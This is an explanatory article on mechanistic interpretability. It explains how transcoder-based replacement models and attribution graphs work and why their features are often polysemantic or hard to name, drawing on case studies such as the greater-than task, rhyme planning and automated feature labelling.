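# Why features in replacement models are often polysemantic or hard to name

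## What is a replacement model, and what would a clear feature look like?

A replacement model is a stand-in for a neural network, built so that people can follow its computation step by step. Researchers take a trained language model and replace the components that are hardest to read with a large set of learned units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to a concept a person could name, such as "a year" or "the word Digital". The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what networks do by describing their internal mechanisms.

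Many features match a concept. Others respond to a mixture of unrelated things, or to a case so narrow that the feature's purpose is hard to guess, and there are some that nobody has been able to name. One reason is that the training procedure does not measure whether anyone can understand the features it produces.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the last one into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Attention heads copy information into it from earlier positions, and the attention pattern records how much each position draws on the others. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on one position at a time.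 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer's work on the residual stream $x$ in two steps (the attention terms also depend on earlier positions):

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream is always a sum of contributions, and a researcher can trace any part of it to its source. The MLP makes this tracing harder. It consists of neurons, often thousands per layer. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed output vector scaled by the result. Because the function is nonlinear, the effect of one input on a neuron depends on all the other inputs.

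The obvious approach of reading an MLP neuron by neuron gave discouraging results for years, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them.

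### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Under this hypothesis, a concept is a direction in activation space, and a single neuron contributes to many directions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a network small enough to inspect completely. The network squeezes a list of concept strengths $x$ into fewer numbers and then tries to recover the list:

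$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one concept, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. In one case, the network had two dimensions for five concepts. When the concepts were present most of the time, the trained network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the concepts were rare, it represented more of them, in directions that were no longer all at right angles. This causes interference, where the presence of one concept looks like a faint presence of its neighbours. Rarity limits the interference because neighbours seldom occur together, and a negative $b$ lets the ReLU cut off faint signals.

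Elhage and colleagues added that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They also found it hard to define the packed concepts, and provisionally defined them as "neurons in sufficiently large models", which ties a concept to the neurons that a big enough network would have. Nobody has an independent list of the concepts inside a real language model to check a set of features against.

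Polysemanticity can occur without superposition. Suppose a network with two neurons stores two concepts along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, so they are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the network has as many neurons as concepts.

Researchers disagree about whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that pick up related meanings as they learn. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits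 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, a kind of learned dictionary described below. On the other side, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a greater number. If neurons are mostly readable, some polysemantic features may be mixtures that the dictionary introduced.

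### A dictionary for two neurons

Take a layer with two neurons and a world with three concepts. Concept A activates the neurons as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (1, 1). Neuron 1 responds to A and C, neuron 2 to B and C, and neither has a clean meaning. Now let three features read the same two numbers, $n_1$ and $n_2$:

$$a_A = \text{ReLU}(n_1 - n_2), \quad a_B = \text{ReLU}(n_2 - n_1), \quad a_C = \text{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$$

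| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each concept now has its own unit. If the features write back the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), they also rebuild the neurons' activations exactly. A set like this is called a dictionary, and it has more features than the layer has neurons.

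But (1, 1) could also mean that A and B are both present and that there is no concept C at all. Olah (2023) works through the same ambiguity with coloured shapes in *Distributed Representations*. A network might have one unit for "green square", or it might represent "green" and "square" separately and let them combine, which Olah calls composition. Composition and superposition compete for the same space. If A and B often occur together, (1, 1) has to represent that combination and cannot also represent C. The network can use the pattern for something else only if A and B rarely occur together.

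A training procedure that favors few active features will explain (1, 1) by feature C rather than by A and B, because C takes one active feature instead of two. It does this whether or not C matches how the network works. Sometimes the network does represent C as a single concept. In other cases, the dictionary has created a feature for the co-occurrence of two concepts that the network handles separately. The reconstructed activations are perfect either way. Sparsity is an assumption about how networks represent things, and the activations alone cannot confirm it. The same bias toward one specific feature over two general ones may also contribute to feature splitting, in which a single concept comes out as many narrow features.

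### What a transcoder learns

Real dictionaries have thousands to millions of features, and researchers train them instead of writing them by hand. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, which is harder. Dunefsky and colleagues define the transcoder with two equations.

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

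Each feature has an encoder vector, the direction it reads, and a decoder vector, the direction it writes. The entries of $z$ are the features' activations. Since the transcoder bridges the MLP's nonlinearity, a feature's direct influence through the residual stream on a later feature at the same token equals its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. This dot product is the same for every prompt. With an SAE, the corresponding factor would depend on whatever else the MLP was computing.

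A feature's encoder vector can suggest what the feature represents, even without example text. For one feature in GPT-2's first MLP, Dunefsky and colleagues computed how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate it. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

The per-layer kind of transcoder serves one MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the paper in which the AI company Anthropic set out its method for attribution graphs, use a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Its features read at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

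$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero, so weak matches do not activate a feature. The estimate $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is the sum of the contributions to that layer from all features up to it. Models often repeat or amplify the same signal over many layers. A CLT can represent the repeated signal with one feature, while per-layer transcoders need a chain of near-duplicates. Anthropic trained CLTs of up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model released in October 2024. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trained one with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of the open model Llama-3.2-1B, in 17 hours on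 eight GPUs.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \left\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\right\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The reconstruction loss rewards any set of features whose sum is close to the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$, whatever those features respond to. The sparsity loss favors using few active features per token. Its tanh flattens out, so the penalty barely increases when a strongly active feature grows stronger, and it behaves roughly like a count of active features. The activation is multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vectors because a feature could otherwise avoid the penalty by keeping its activation tiny and its decoder vectors very large. The constant $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity.

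Neither loss includes a term for interpretability, so a polysemantic feature could survive both. If two unrelated concepts never occur on the same token, one feature that serves both adds no more to the sparsity penalty on any given token than two separate features would, and it leaves a place in the dictionary free for something else. Only the reconstruction loss creates pressure to separate them, and only to the extent that the two concepts require different MLP outputs. Draye and colleagues describe the reconstruction loss as itself a proxy for the replacement score, which measures how much of an attribution graph runs through features. They found that optimising the score directly gave unstable and noisy results.

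### From transcoder to attribution graph

To turn a trained CLT into a replacement model, we replace the MLP's output at each layer with the sum of the features' outputs to that layer, and leave attention unchanged. The features then read a residual stream partly produced by other features, which differs from the one used in training, and errors build up from layer to layer. The replacement model built from the largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

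For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues study each prompt with a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and fix the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the values it produced. Then, at every layer and position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate as a constant. On that prompt, every activation and logit now equals the original's. The match comes from the corrections, so it is not evidence that both models take the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare this model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the two models work by the same steps, and researchers estimate it by perturbing both and comparing the effects.

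Freezing makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear, and an attribution graph is a drawing of those influences. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for computing such graphs, list four types of node:

- input nodes, one for each token of the prompt;
- feature nodes, one for each active feature at each position;
- error nodes, which stand for the added corrections and have no incoming edges, since nothing in the graph explains them;
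- logit nodes, for the likeliest next tokens.

The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and the matrix $J$ describes how the frozen model carries a vector from the source's position and the layer where it writes to the target's position and layer, through residual connections and attention heads. Apart from any bias, the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 3 and receives 2.5 from an earlier feature, 1.5 from a token and −0.5 from an error node. The total is 3.5, so the feature fires, and the edges account for all of it.

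Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information attention moved but not why. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by influencing where the model attends, which their method leaves out.

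Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Calling the resulting matrix $A$, it adds up the strength of all paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

It uses $B$ to calculate how much each node influences the logits. It keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence, then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary. For a similar acronym prompt, a node threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes, the default of 0.8 left 55, and 0.7 left 27.

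A person then reads what is left, usually starting by grouping features. In the "DAG" graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with a D, and all three features push the same later features, so the researchers treat them as one supernode. The finished diagram runs from supernodes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through supernodes for saying the right letter in the right place, to the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) treat such diagrams as hypotheses about the original model that still need to be tested on it.

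### Three tests of a clear feature

A diagram of this kind is only as reliable as its labels. It makes sense to call a feature clear, and to trust its label, when its activating examples share one concept, its effect on the output fits that concept, and changing its activation changes the model's behaviour as expected for that concept.

The activation test takes the least effort. Researchers run the model over a large body of text and look at the passages where the feature fires, from the strongest activations down to the weakest. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from the 410-million-parameter model Pythia, without knowing which were which. They saw an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The result depends on how many of the weaker activations researchers read, because a feature's weak activations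 are often polysemantic even when its strong ones fit a single pattern.

The output test multiplies a feature's decoder vector by the matrix that converts the residual stream to logits, which gives the tokens that the feature directly promotes and suppresses. This is most informative in late layers. Early features act mainly through other features, so one has to look at their outgoing edges instead.

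In the intervention test, researchers change the feature's activation in the original model and observe the effects. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph contains a group of "Texas" features between the prompt and the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed that group and switched on "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If researchers hold attention fixed, their method of changing a feature almost guarantees a direct effect on other features, so the informative results are the indirect effects and, above all, the model's final answer. The result also depends on the strength of the change. In the "DAG" example, reversing the sign of the "say _A" supernode, which contains a single feature, barely changed the output, and the researchers needed five times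 that strength to see an effect.

A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. Arithmetic gives the clearest case, because one can plot a feature's activation over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues had labelled one feature "sum ends in 5" based on what came next in ordinary text examples. The label fits the output test, since the feature promotes numbers ending in 5. But the plot showed that it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, an intermediate step towards the sum. A feature that reads the two numbers directly could not have detected the sum in general, because its input before the threshold is a constant plus a contribution from each number. The inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore add up to the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the input is positive for both of the sums that make 5, it is also positive for at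 least one of the other two.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron with the opposite mismatch in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron promotes the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its concept is obvious from its output, yet the automatic description of when it activates does not mention John.

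Interventions can also give results that only partly match what the feature labels predict. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the "ends in 6" features made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and computed the ones digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Many interventions also act on whole supernodes, which can hide an unclear feature within the group. When the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one of the features in the "Michael Jordan" supernode responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the player. Suppressing the supernode still has the expected large effect on "basketball", even though that feature's examples would not lead a reader to name it after him.

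## What have researchers found when they looked for patterns they expected?

When a feature looks strange, it is usually hard to tell whether the dictionary is at fault. This is easier to judge on a few tasks where researchers know what pattern to expect, because another method has already revealed part of the model's mechanism or because they have found a mechanism in a different model. Some of these searches found the expected pattern mixed with unrelated material, while others found a different pattern or nothing readable.

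### The greater-than task

Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien worked out part of how GPT-2 Small does this. Some MLP neurons suppress the years before the starting year and promote the years after it. The researchers drew a heatmap for each neuron, with a row for each starting year and a column for each predicted year. The colour of each cell shows how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses that prediction.

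Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeats the analysis using the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead of neurons. The CLT has 49,152 features per layer, 589,824 in total, and an L0 of 79. Its token accuracy is 59%, similar to what Anthropic reported for its own CLTs.

Goodfire built an attribution graph only for the 1711 prompt. For each of the ten most likely next tokens, it took the 16 features with the strongest edges to that token, for a total of 160 before removing duplicates. It then ran about 100 versions of the prompt, one for each starting year, and drew a heatmap for each feature. Goodfire chose the nine features in its write-up by hand because their interpretations were clear or interesting, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the 160 is readable. Seven of the nine are listed here.

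| Feature | Starting years that activate it | Predicted years it promotes | Where it fires in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | little dependence on the year | above 12 weakly, above 60 strongly | larger years in passages full of dates |
| 407684 | little dependence on the year | above about 15 | before the largest number in a series, including prices and percentages |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | from 10 to about 30 | before larger numbers, within the same range |
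| 349410 | 11 only | around 11 | before numbers under 30, in many contexts |
| 402486 | under 27 | the same low range | before numbers under 31 |
| 399423 | odd years | even years | before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons" |
| 475549 | mostly years ending in 1 | years ending in 2 | before a 2 in lists, dates and timestamps |

To read these heatmaps, it helps to write out what Goodfire computed. For feature $f$, starting year $Y$ and predicted year $Z$, the entry is

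$$H_f(Y, Z) = a_f(Y)\,\Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec},f}^{\ell},\; u_Z \Big\rangle$$

where $a_f(Y)$ is the feature's activation, the sum runs over all the layers the feature writes to, and $u_Z$ is the direction that raises the logit of $Z$. Only the first factor depends on the starting year. Every row of the heatmap is therefore the same profile of promoted and suppressed years, scaled up or down. No single feature can shift the boundary between "too early" and "late enough" as the starting year changes. Essentially the same is true of a single neuron. The comparison has to come from several units that are active for different starting years, each promoting the years above its own range. Together they form a staircase that approximates "greater than".

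Feature 461858 looks like one step of that staircase. It is active only for starting years 6 to 14, promotes years from 10 to about 30 and suppresses later ones. Seen alone, it resembles an entry in a lookup table more than a rule about numbers, but Goodfire suspects that many similar features would appear for other starting years. A feature this narrow makes sense if the model splits the comparison across many features.

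Feature 425104 is harder to interpret. It has the strongest edge to the answer "18", and its text examples seem to show a comparison, because it fires on the larger years in chronological passages, including one date in Roman numerals. But the heatmap barely depends on the starting year. The feature promotes 62 after 1790 just as it does after 1711, so it cannot be comparing 62 with the starting year. Goodfire does not know why the examples and the heatmap disagree. It suggests that the heatmap leaves out interactions with other features, and that a method designed for ordinary transformer components may not suit features that write to many layers. Another possibility is that dates in chronological text usually increase, so a feature that just promotes large numbers would have much the same top examples as one that compares years.

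Feature 349410 has the opposite mismatch. It responds to only the starting year 11 on the test prompts, but fires before all kinds of small numbers in ordinary text.

Some influential features seem unrelated to the task. Feature 402486, which ranks 14th of 137 in influence, favours small numbers, and Goodfire describes it as an inverse greater-than mechanism. It may still help the model avoid answers like 1790, because a war that began in 1711 probably ended within a decade or two. Another feature promotes multiples of 5 and suppresses their neighbours. Goodfire found no clear counterparts among the 2023 neurons for some of these number features.

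The biggest surprise was the parity feature, 399423. When the starting year is odd, it promotes even years and suppresses odd ones, and it ranks sixth of 146 in its effect on the answer "20". In ordinary text it fires on the "and" of "pros and cons" and the "or" of "right or wrong". Goodfire interprets this as one abstract concept, opposition, with odd and even as a special case. The feature could instead be polysemantic, responding to two unrelated things, number parity and contrasting phrases. The heatmaps and text examples fit both interpretations.

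Goodfire counts the replication as a success. The CLT produced relevant and readable features without the laborious interventions of the 2023 study, though the results were "somewhat less clean" than those from the neurons. Goodfire acknowledges that choosing features on one prompt may explain part of the mess. An earlier transcoder study of the same task supports this suspicion. It used a per-layer transcoder for a single MLP in GPT-2 Small and ranked features by how much their activation varied over all 100 starting years. The top three features fit the staircase pattern, as they promoted the years after those that activated them most. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features also reproduced the behaviour better than the same number of neurons did. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, because it promoted all years about equally. The different selection method therefore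 gave cleaner features at the top of the list, but the comparison is loose because the two studies also used different kinds of transcoder.

### Expected features in mixed company

Anthropic's researchers found similar mixtures in their own graphs. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode contains features sensitive to the name "Michael", an early feature that already detects the full name, features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features that respond to Jordan and to unrelated concepts, including the one that activates more strongly on "synergy". The researchers kept such features as long as one facet of their meaning was relevant to the prompt.

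This is reasonable within one prompt, because the word "synergy" does not occur in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and the feature's other meaning is therefore unlikely to be what activated it. But the label describes only the feature's role in that prompt, and would mislead anyone who saw the same feature activate on a business report. The graph also can't show why the two meanings share a feature.

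Some extra facets are less puzzling. In the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found a Texas feature that responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal facet is irrelevant to the question, but it is easy to see why a Texas feature is active.

The expected pattern is also sometimes fairly clean. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave five open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. If the model chooses the noun first, the graph should contain an "accountant" feature that pushes towards "an", and they found such features. These features responded to the word in general, not only when the model was about to say it.

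Hanna and Ameisen then tested these planning features in the models. They included any feature that was active on the last token and either promoted the planned word or had it in at least five of the feature's ten strongest text examples. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". On prompts that the models had got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. For words that take "a", the interventions had almost no effect, presumably because the models produce "a" by default. Even on "an" prompts, only a modest share of the influence in the graphs ran through the planning features. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest ran through features that promote an article of either kind.

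A Spanish version of the task went less well. To choose between "el" and "la", a model needs the gender of the noun that follows. The graphs contained features for that noun, but they fired on the English word, which has no gender. Someone checking only whether the concept was present would have counted this as a success, even though the features lacked the gender information the task requires.

The same mixture appears in an August 2025 review of circuit research by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. By then, several groups had written their own software for attribution graphs and reproduced many of Anthropic's findings. The review describes their graphs as generally sensible, with expected and unexpected mechanisms, but "with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces". The groups studied small models, whose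 behaviours were often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The review also describes an expected pattern that does not appear. Other methods suggest that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition contain lookup-table features for particular combinations of inputs. The review suggests that the transcoder has "shattered" a geometric structure, because its training rewards preserving information but not shape. It also points out that a single graph can trace how the model computes 57 + 39, but researchers may see a general rule for addition only by comparing many prompts.

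### Looking for a planned rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written the second line. When they suppressed both features and switched on a "green" feature from another poem, this affected the final word only if they did it at the newline. They took this as evidence that the model plans its rhymes. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, either the CLT had no feature for the word or the model had not planned.

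Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in the Qwen-3 models, using 985 opening lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. The larger models' graphs contained a readable circuit, but a different one. The model starts the second line with little planning. Towards the end of the line, "near end of line" features become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it picks up features for the rhyming sound. These eventually lead it to a word that fits.

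These rhyme features include separate ones for the vowel and the final "d" in the ending "-ayed". The text examples that activate them most strongly are mostly word fragments, sometimes with unusual spellings of the sound. The features are easy to dismiss as meaningless because the fragments share a pronunciation rather than a meaning.

To test whether the sound features amounted to planning, Hanna and Ameisen reversed them at the end of the first line and switched on those of another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in roughly 40% of cases, so the features do influence the final word. The words leading up to it also changed, but not in a way that made the new rhyme more likely. While the researchers kept steering, the models were equally likely to produce it after the original wording and the new wording. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model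 had features for a specific upcoming word. One for "night", for example, was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen think this could be the beginning of a planning mechanism that becomes more reliable in larger models.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested still smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using openly available CLTs. Jacopin ran the suppress-and-inject experiment on seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme. In each, the intervention worked at only one position, which looks like Anthropic's result. But in six of the seven, that position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyming word, and in the other it was one token earlier. Intervening at the newline had no effect on the rhyme. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations.

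The intervention worked at the last token, where every feature that Jacopin suppressed or injected had an activation of zero. Suppressing an inactive feature only adds its decoder vector with the sign reversed. The experiment therefore reproduced the shape of the original plot by pushing the output in a chosen direction, without changing anything the model was using.

Jacopin had no software for building attribution graphs with these CLTs, and instead chose features whose decoder vectors promote rhyming words. Because that method could miss a plan, Jacopin also classified every feature active at the newline, and found no concentration of features that promote the upcoming rhyme. For one prompt on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, these features made up 0.00% of active features at newlines and 0.28% at ordinary positions within lines.

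The most informative test did not use a transcoder. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical through the third line except for that line's last word, which set a different rhyme. Jacopin then replaced Gemma's entire internal state at the newline after that line, at every layer, with the state from the other poem. Gemma switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain. The newline states of the two poems differed, so they contained some information about the last word, but that information had no detectable effect on the next rhyme.

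The dictionary probably didn't miss a plan at the newline, because this model doesn't seem to make one there. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition, not a refutation, since larger models may well plan, which agrees with the trend Hanna and Ameisen saw across model sizes. But the results also depended heavily on the choice of CLT. With one CLT, the injected word reached a probability of 0.48, while others never raised it above 0.000005. Within a single combination, swapping one injected feature for another changed the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times. Testing only one CLT or one feature could therefore have led to very different conclusions.

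### Graphs with no readable explanation

In a LessWrong post, David reports a negative result on GPT-2 Small. The project used sparse autoencoders, not transcoders, and an existing algorithm that estimates influence from gradients. Each feature gets a score equal to its activation times the gradient of the loss,

$$n_f = f \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

which approximates the feature's contribution to the model's prediction error. Edges estimate how much of that contribution passes through later features. David reasoned that if a graph explains a prediction, the last feature before the output should at least fit the predicted token. For five prompts, the top features were these:

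| Prompt | Likeliest next token | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")", 82% | closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan", 81% | various surnames for a Michael |
| "Make America Great" | "Again", 95% | capitalised transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question", 6% | "question" |
| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello", 9% | computer code |

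David counts two successes, the parenthesis and "question". His standard is strict, since surnames that go with "Michael" are at least the right kind of answer. Even the parenthesis feature mixes closing brackets with forms of "be", which have no obvious connection.

The features further upstream were harder to interpret. For both successful prompts, David looked at the three strongest influences on the top feature. He could not tell what two of them meant, and the third responded to casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features appeared for both prompts. Since copyright notices and Shakespeare have little in common, these two features may be active on almost any text. The method did recover a chain of features for words starting with C that David had found earlier in a different way, and removing features with a clear meaning had sensible effects on the output.

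David suspects that each autoencoder approximates the model too locally for the pieces to combine into an explanation, and that cross-layer transcoders do better. The post did not test this, and Goodfire's work on the same model tests it only partly. Goodfire examined features with direct edges to the output and picked readable ones by hand, while David's main complaint was about the features that feed into those.

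*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives separate evidence that transcoders recover a model's parts better than autoencoders do. In a test model whose true features are known, the vectors that the transcoder's features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder. So David's result probably makes transcoders look worse than they are. But a cosine similarity of 0.709 is still an angle of about 45 degrees, even though the transcoder's reconstruction error was only 1%.

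The best available success rate for attribution graphs built with a CLT is an informal estimate. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but add that this is difficult to quantify. The figure counts prompts, so it does not mean that three quarters of the features were unreadable. A graph of clear features can still miss the important step, for example when attention carries out that step or when error nodes block the path. The figure also depends on what the researchers found satisfying. Their published case studies come from the successful quarter, and they call them existence proofs and "a biased sample". They write that even in those cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

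## How are features named, and how often do the names hold?

The features in a trained dictionary have no names until a person or a language model labels them, for example as "Texas". In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested labels that a language model had written for transcoder features. A judge, also a language model, read each label and tried to pick out the texts that activate the feature. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure depends heavily on which texts are in the test, and some wrong labels would score well above 80%.

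### Naming one feature by hand

The usual first step in naming a feature is to read the texts that activate it most. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes feature 91 in layer 21 of a transcoder for Google's open model Gemma-2-2B. This feature activates on the word "on" and on certain verbs, for example at the end of "Subsequent work in this direction shall be conducted on". Someone who read only these texts might call it "prepositions and verbs in scientific writing".

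The next step is to read weaker examples and see whether the pattern continues. Ameisen and colleagues show the texts that activate a feature most strongly, together with samples at intervals down to zero activation. Golimblevskaia and colleagues sort a feature's activations into 20 bins by strength and sample from every bin, with extra weight on the strong activations because they are rare.

The next step is to look at the tokens that the feature promotes, and this is the informative step for feature 91. When the researchers let the model continue the feature's texts, the feature contributed to phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", sometimes several words later. After "A new mechanism of tunnelling at macroscopic distances is proposed", the model began a new sentence about what the mechanism is based on. A better name for the feature would be "about to say what something is based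 on".

The last step is to look at the feature's neighbours by reading its incoming and outgoing edges in the attribution graph. Here, attention brings in words such as "work", "targets" and "mechanism", whose basis the text is about to give. These words fit the new name and would have been hard to guess from the word "on".

Early layers contain many input features, which fire on one token or a few closely related ones, and late layers contain many output features, which promote particular tokens. A single list of words is often enough to name either kind. Features in the middle layers take combinations of earlier features as input and act through later ones, so neither their inputs nor their outputs connect directly to words. Ameisen and colleagues labelled these features by considering their contexts, their effects on the output and their neighbours together.

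*Circuit Insights* gives a rough measure of how many features have a simple name of this kind. The researchers searched the weights for tokens with an unusually strong connection to a feature, then ran the model on those tokens and kept the ones that activated it. This produced a confirmed description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the success rate fell in the middle layers. It was lowest in Gemma's layer 12, even though only six features per token are active there on average, so extreme sparsity did not make its features easy to name. GPT-2 had no such dip, so depth can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that the cause is the different way the two newer models encode word order.

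When this method failed on a feature, labels written from example texts also tended to be poor. Most easily named features seem to be about particular tokens.

### Labels written by a language model

Nobody can go through these steps by hand for millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open pipeline that automates a simpler version. It runs the model over 10 million tokens of text and shows a second language model 40 excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. The second model then writes a short label. The researchers estimate that this costs $200 per million features.

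Some features have almost no activating examples to base a label on. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never fired on the sampled text, but only 1% never fired on text closer to the SAE's training data. A feature can therefore lack a name because the researchers drew their examples from the wrong corpus.

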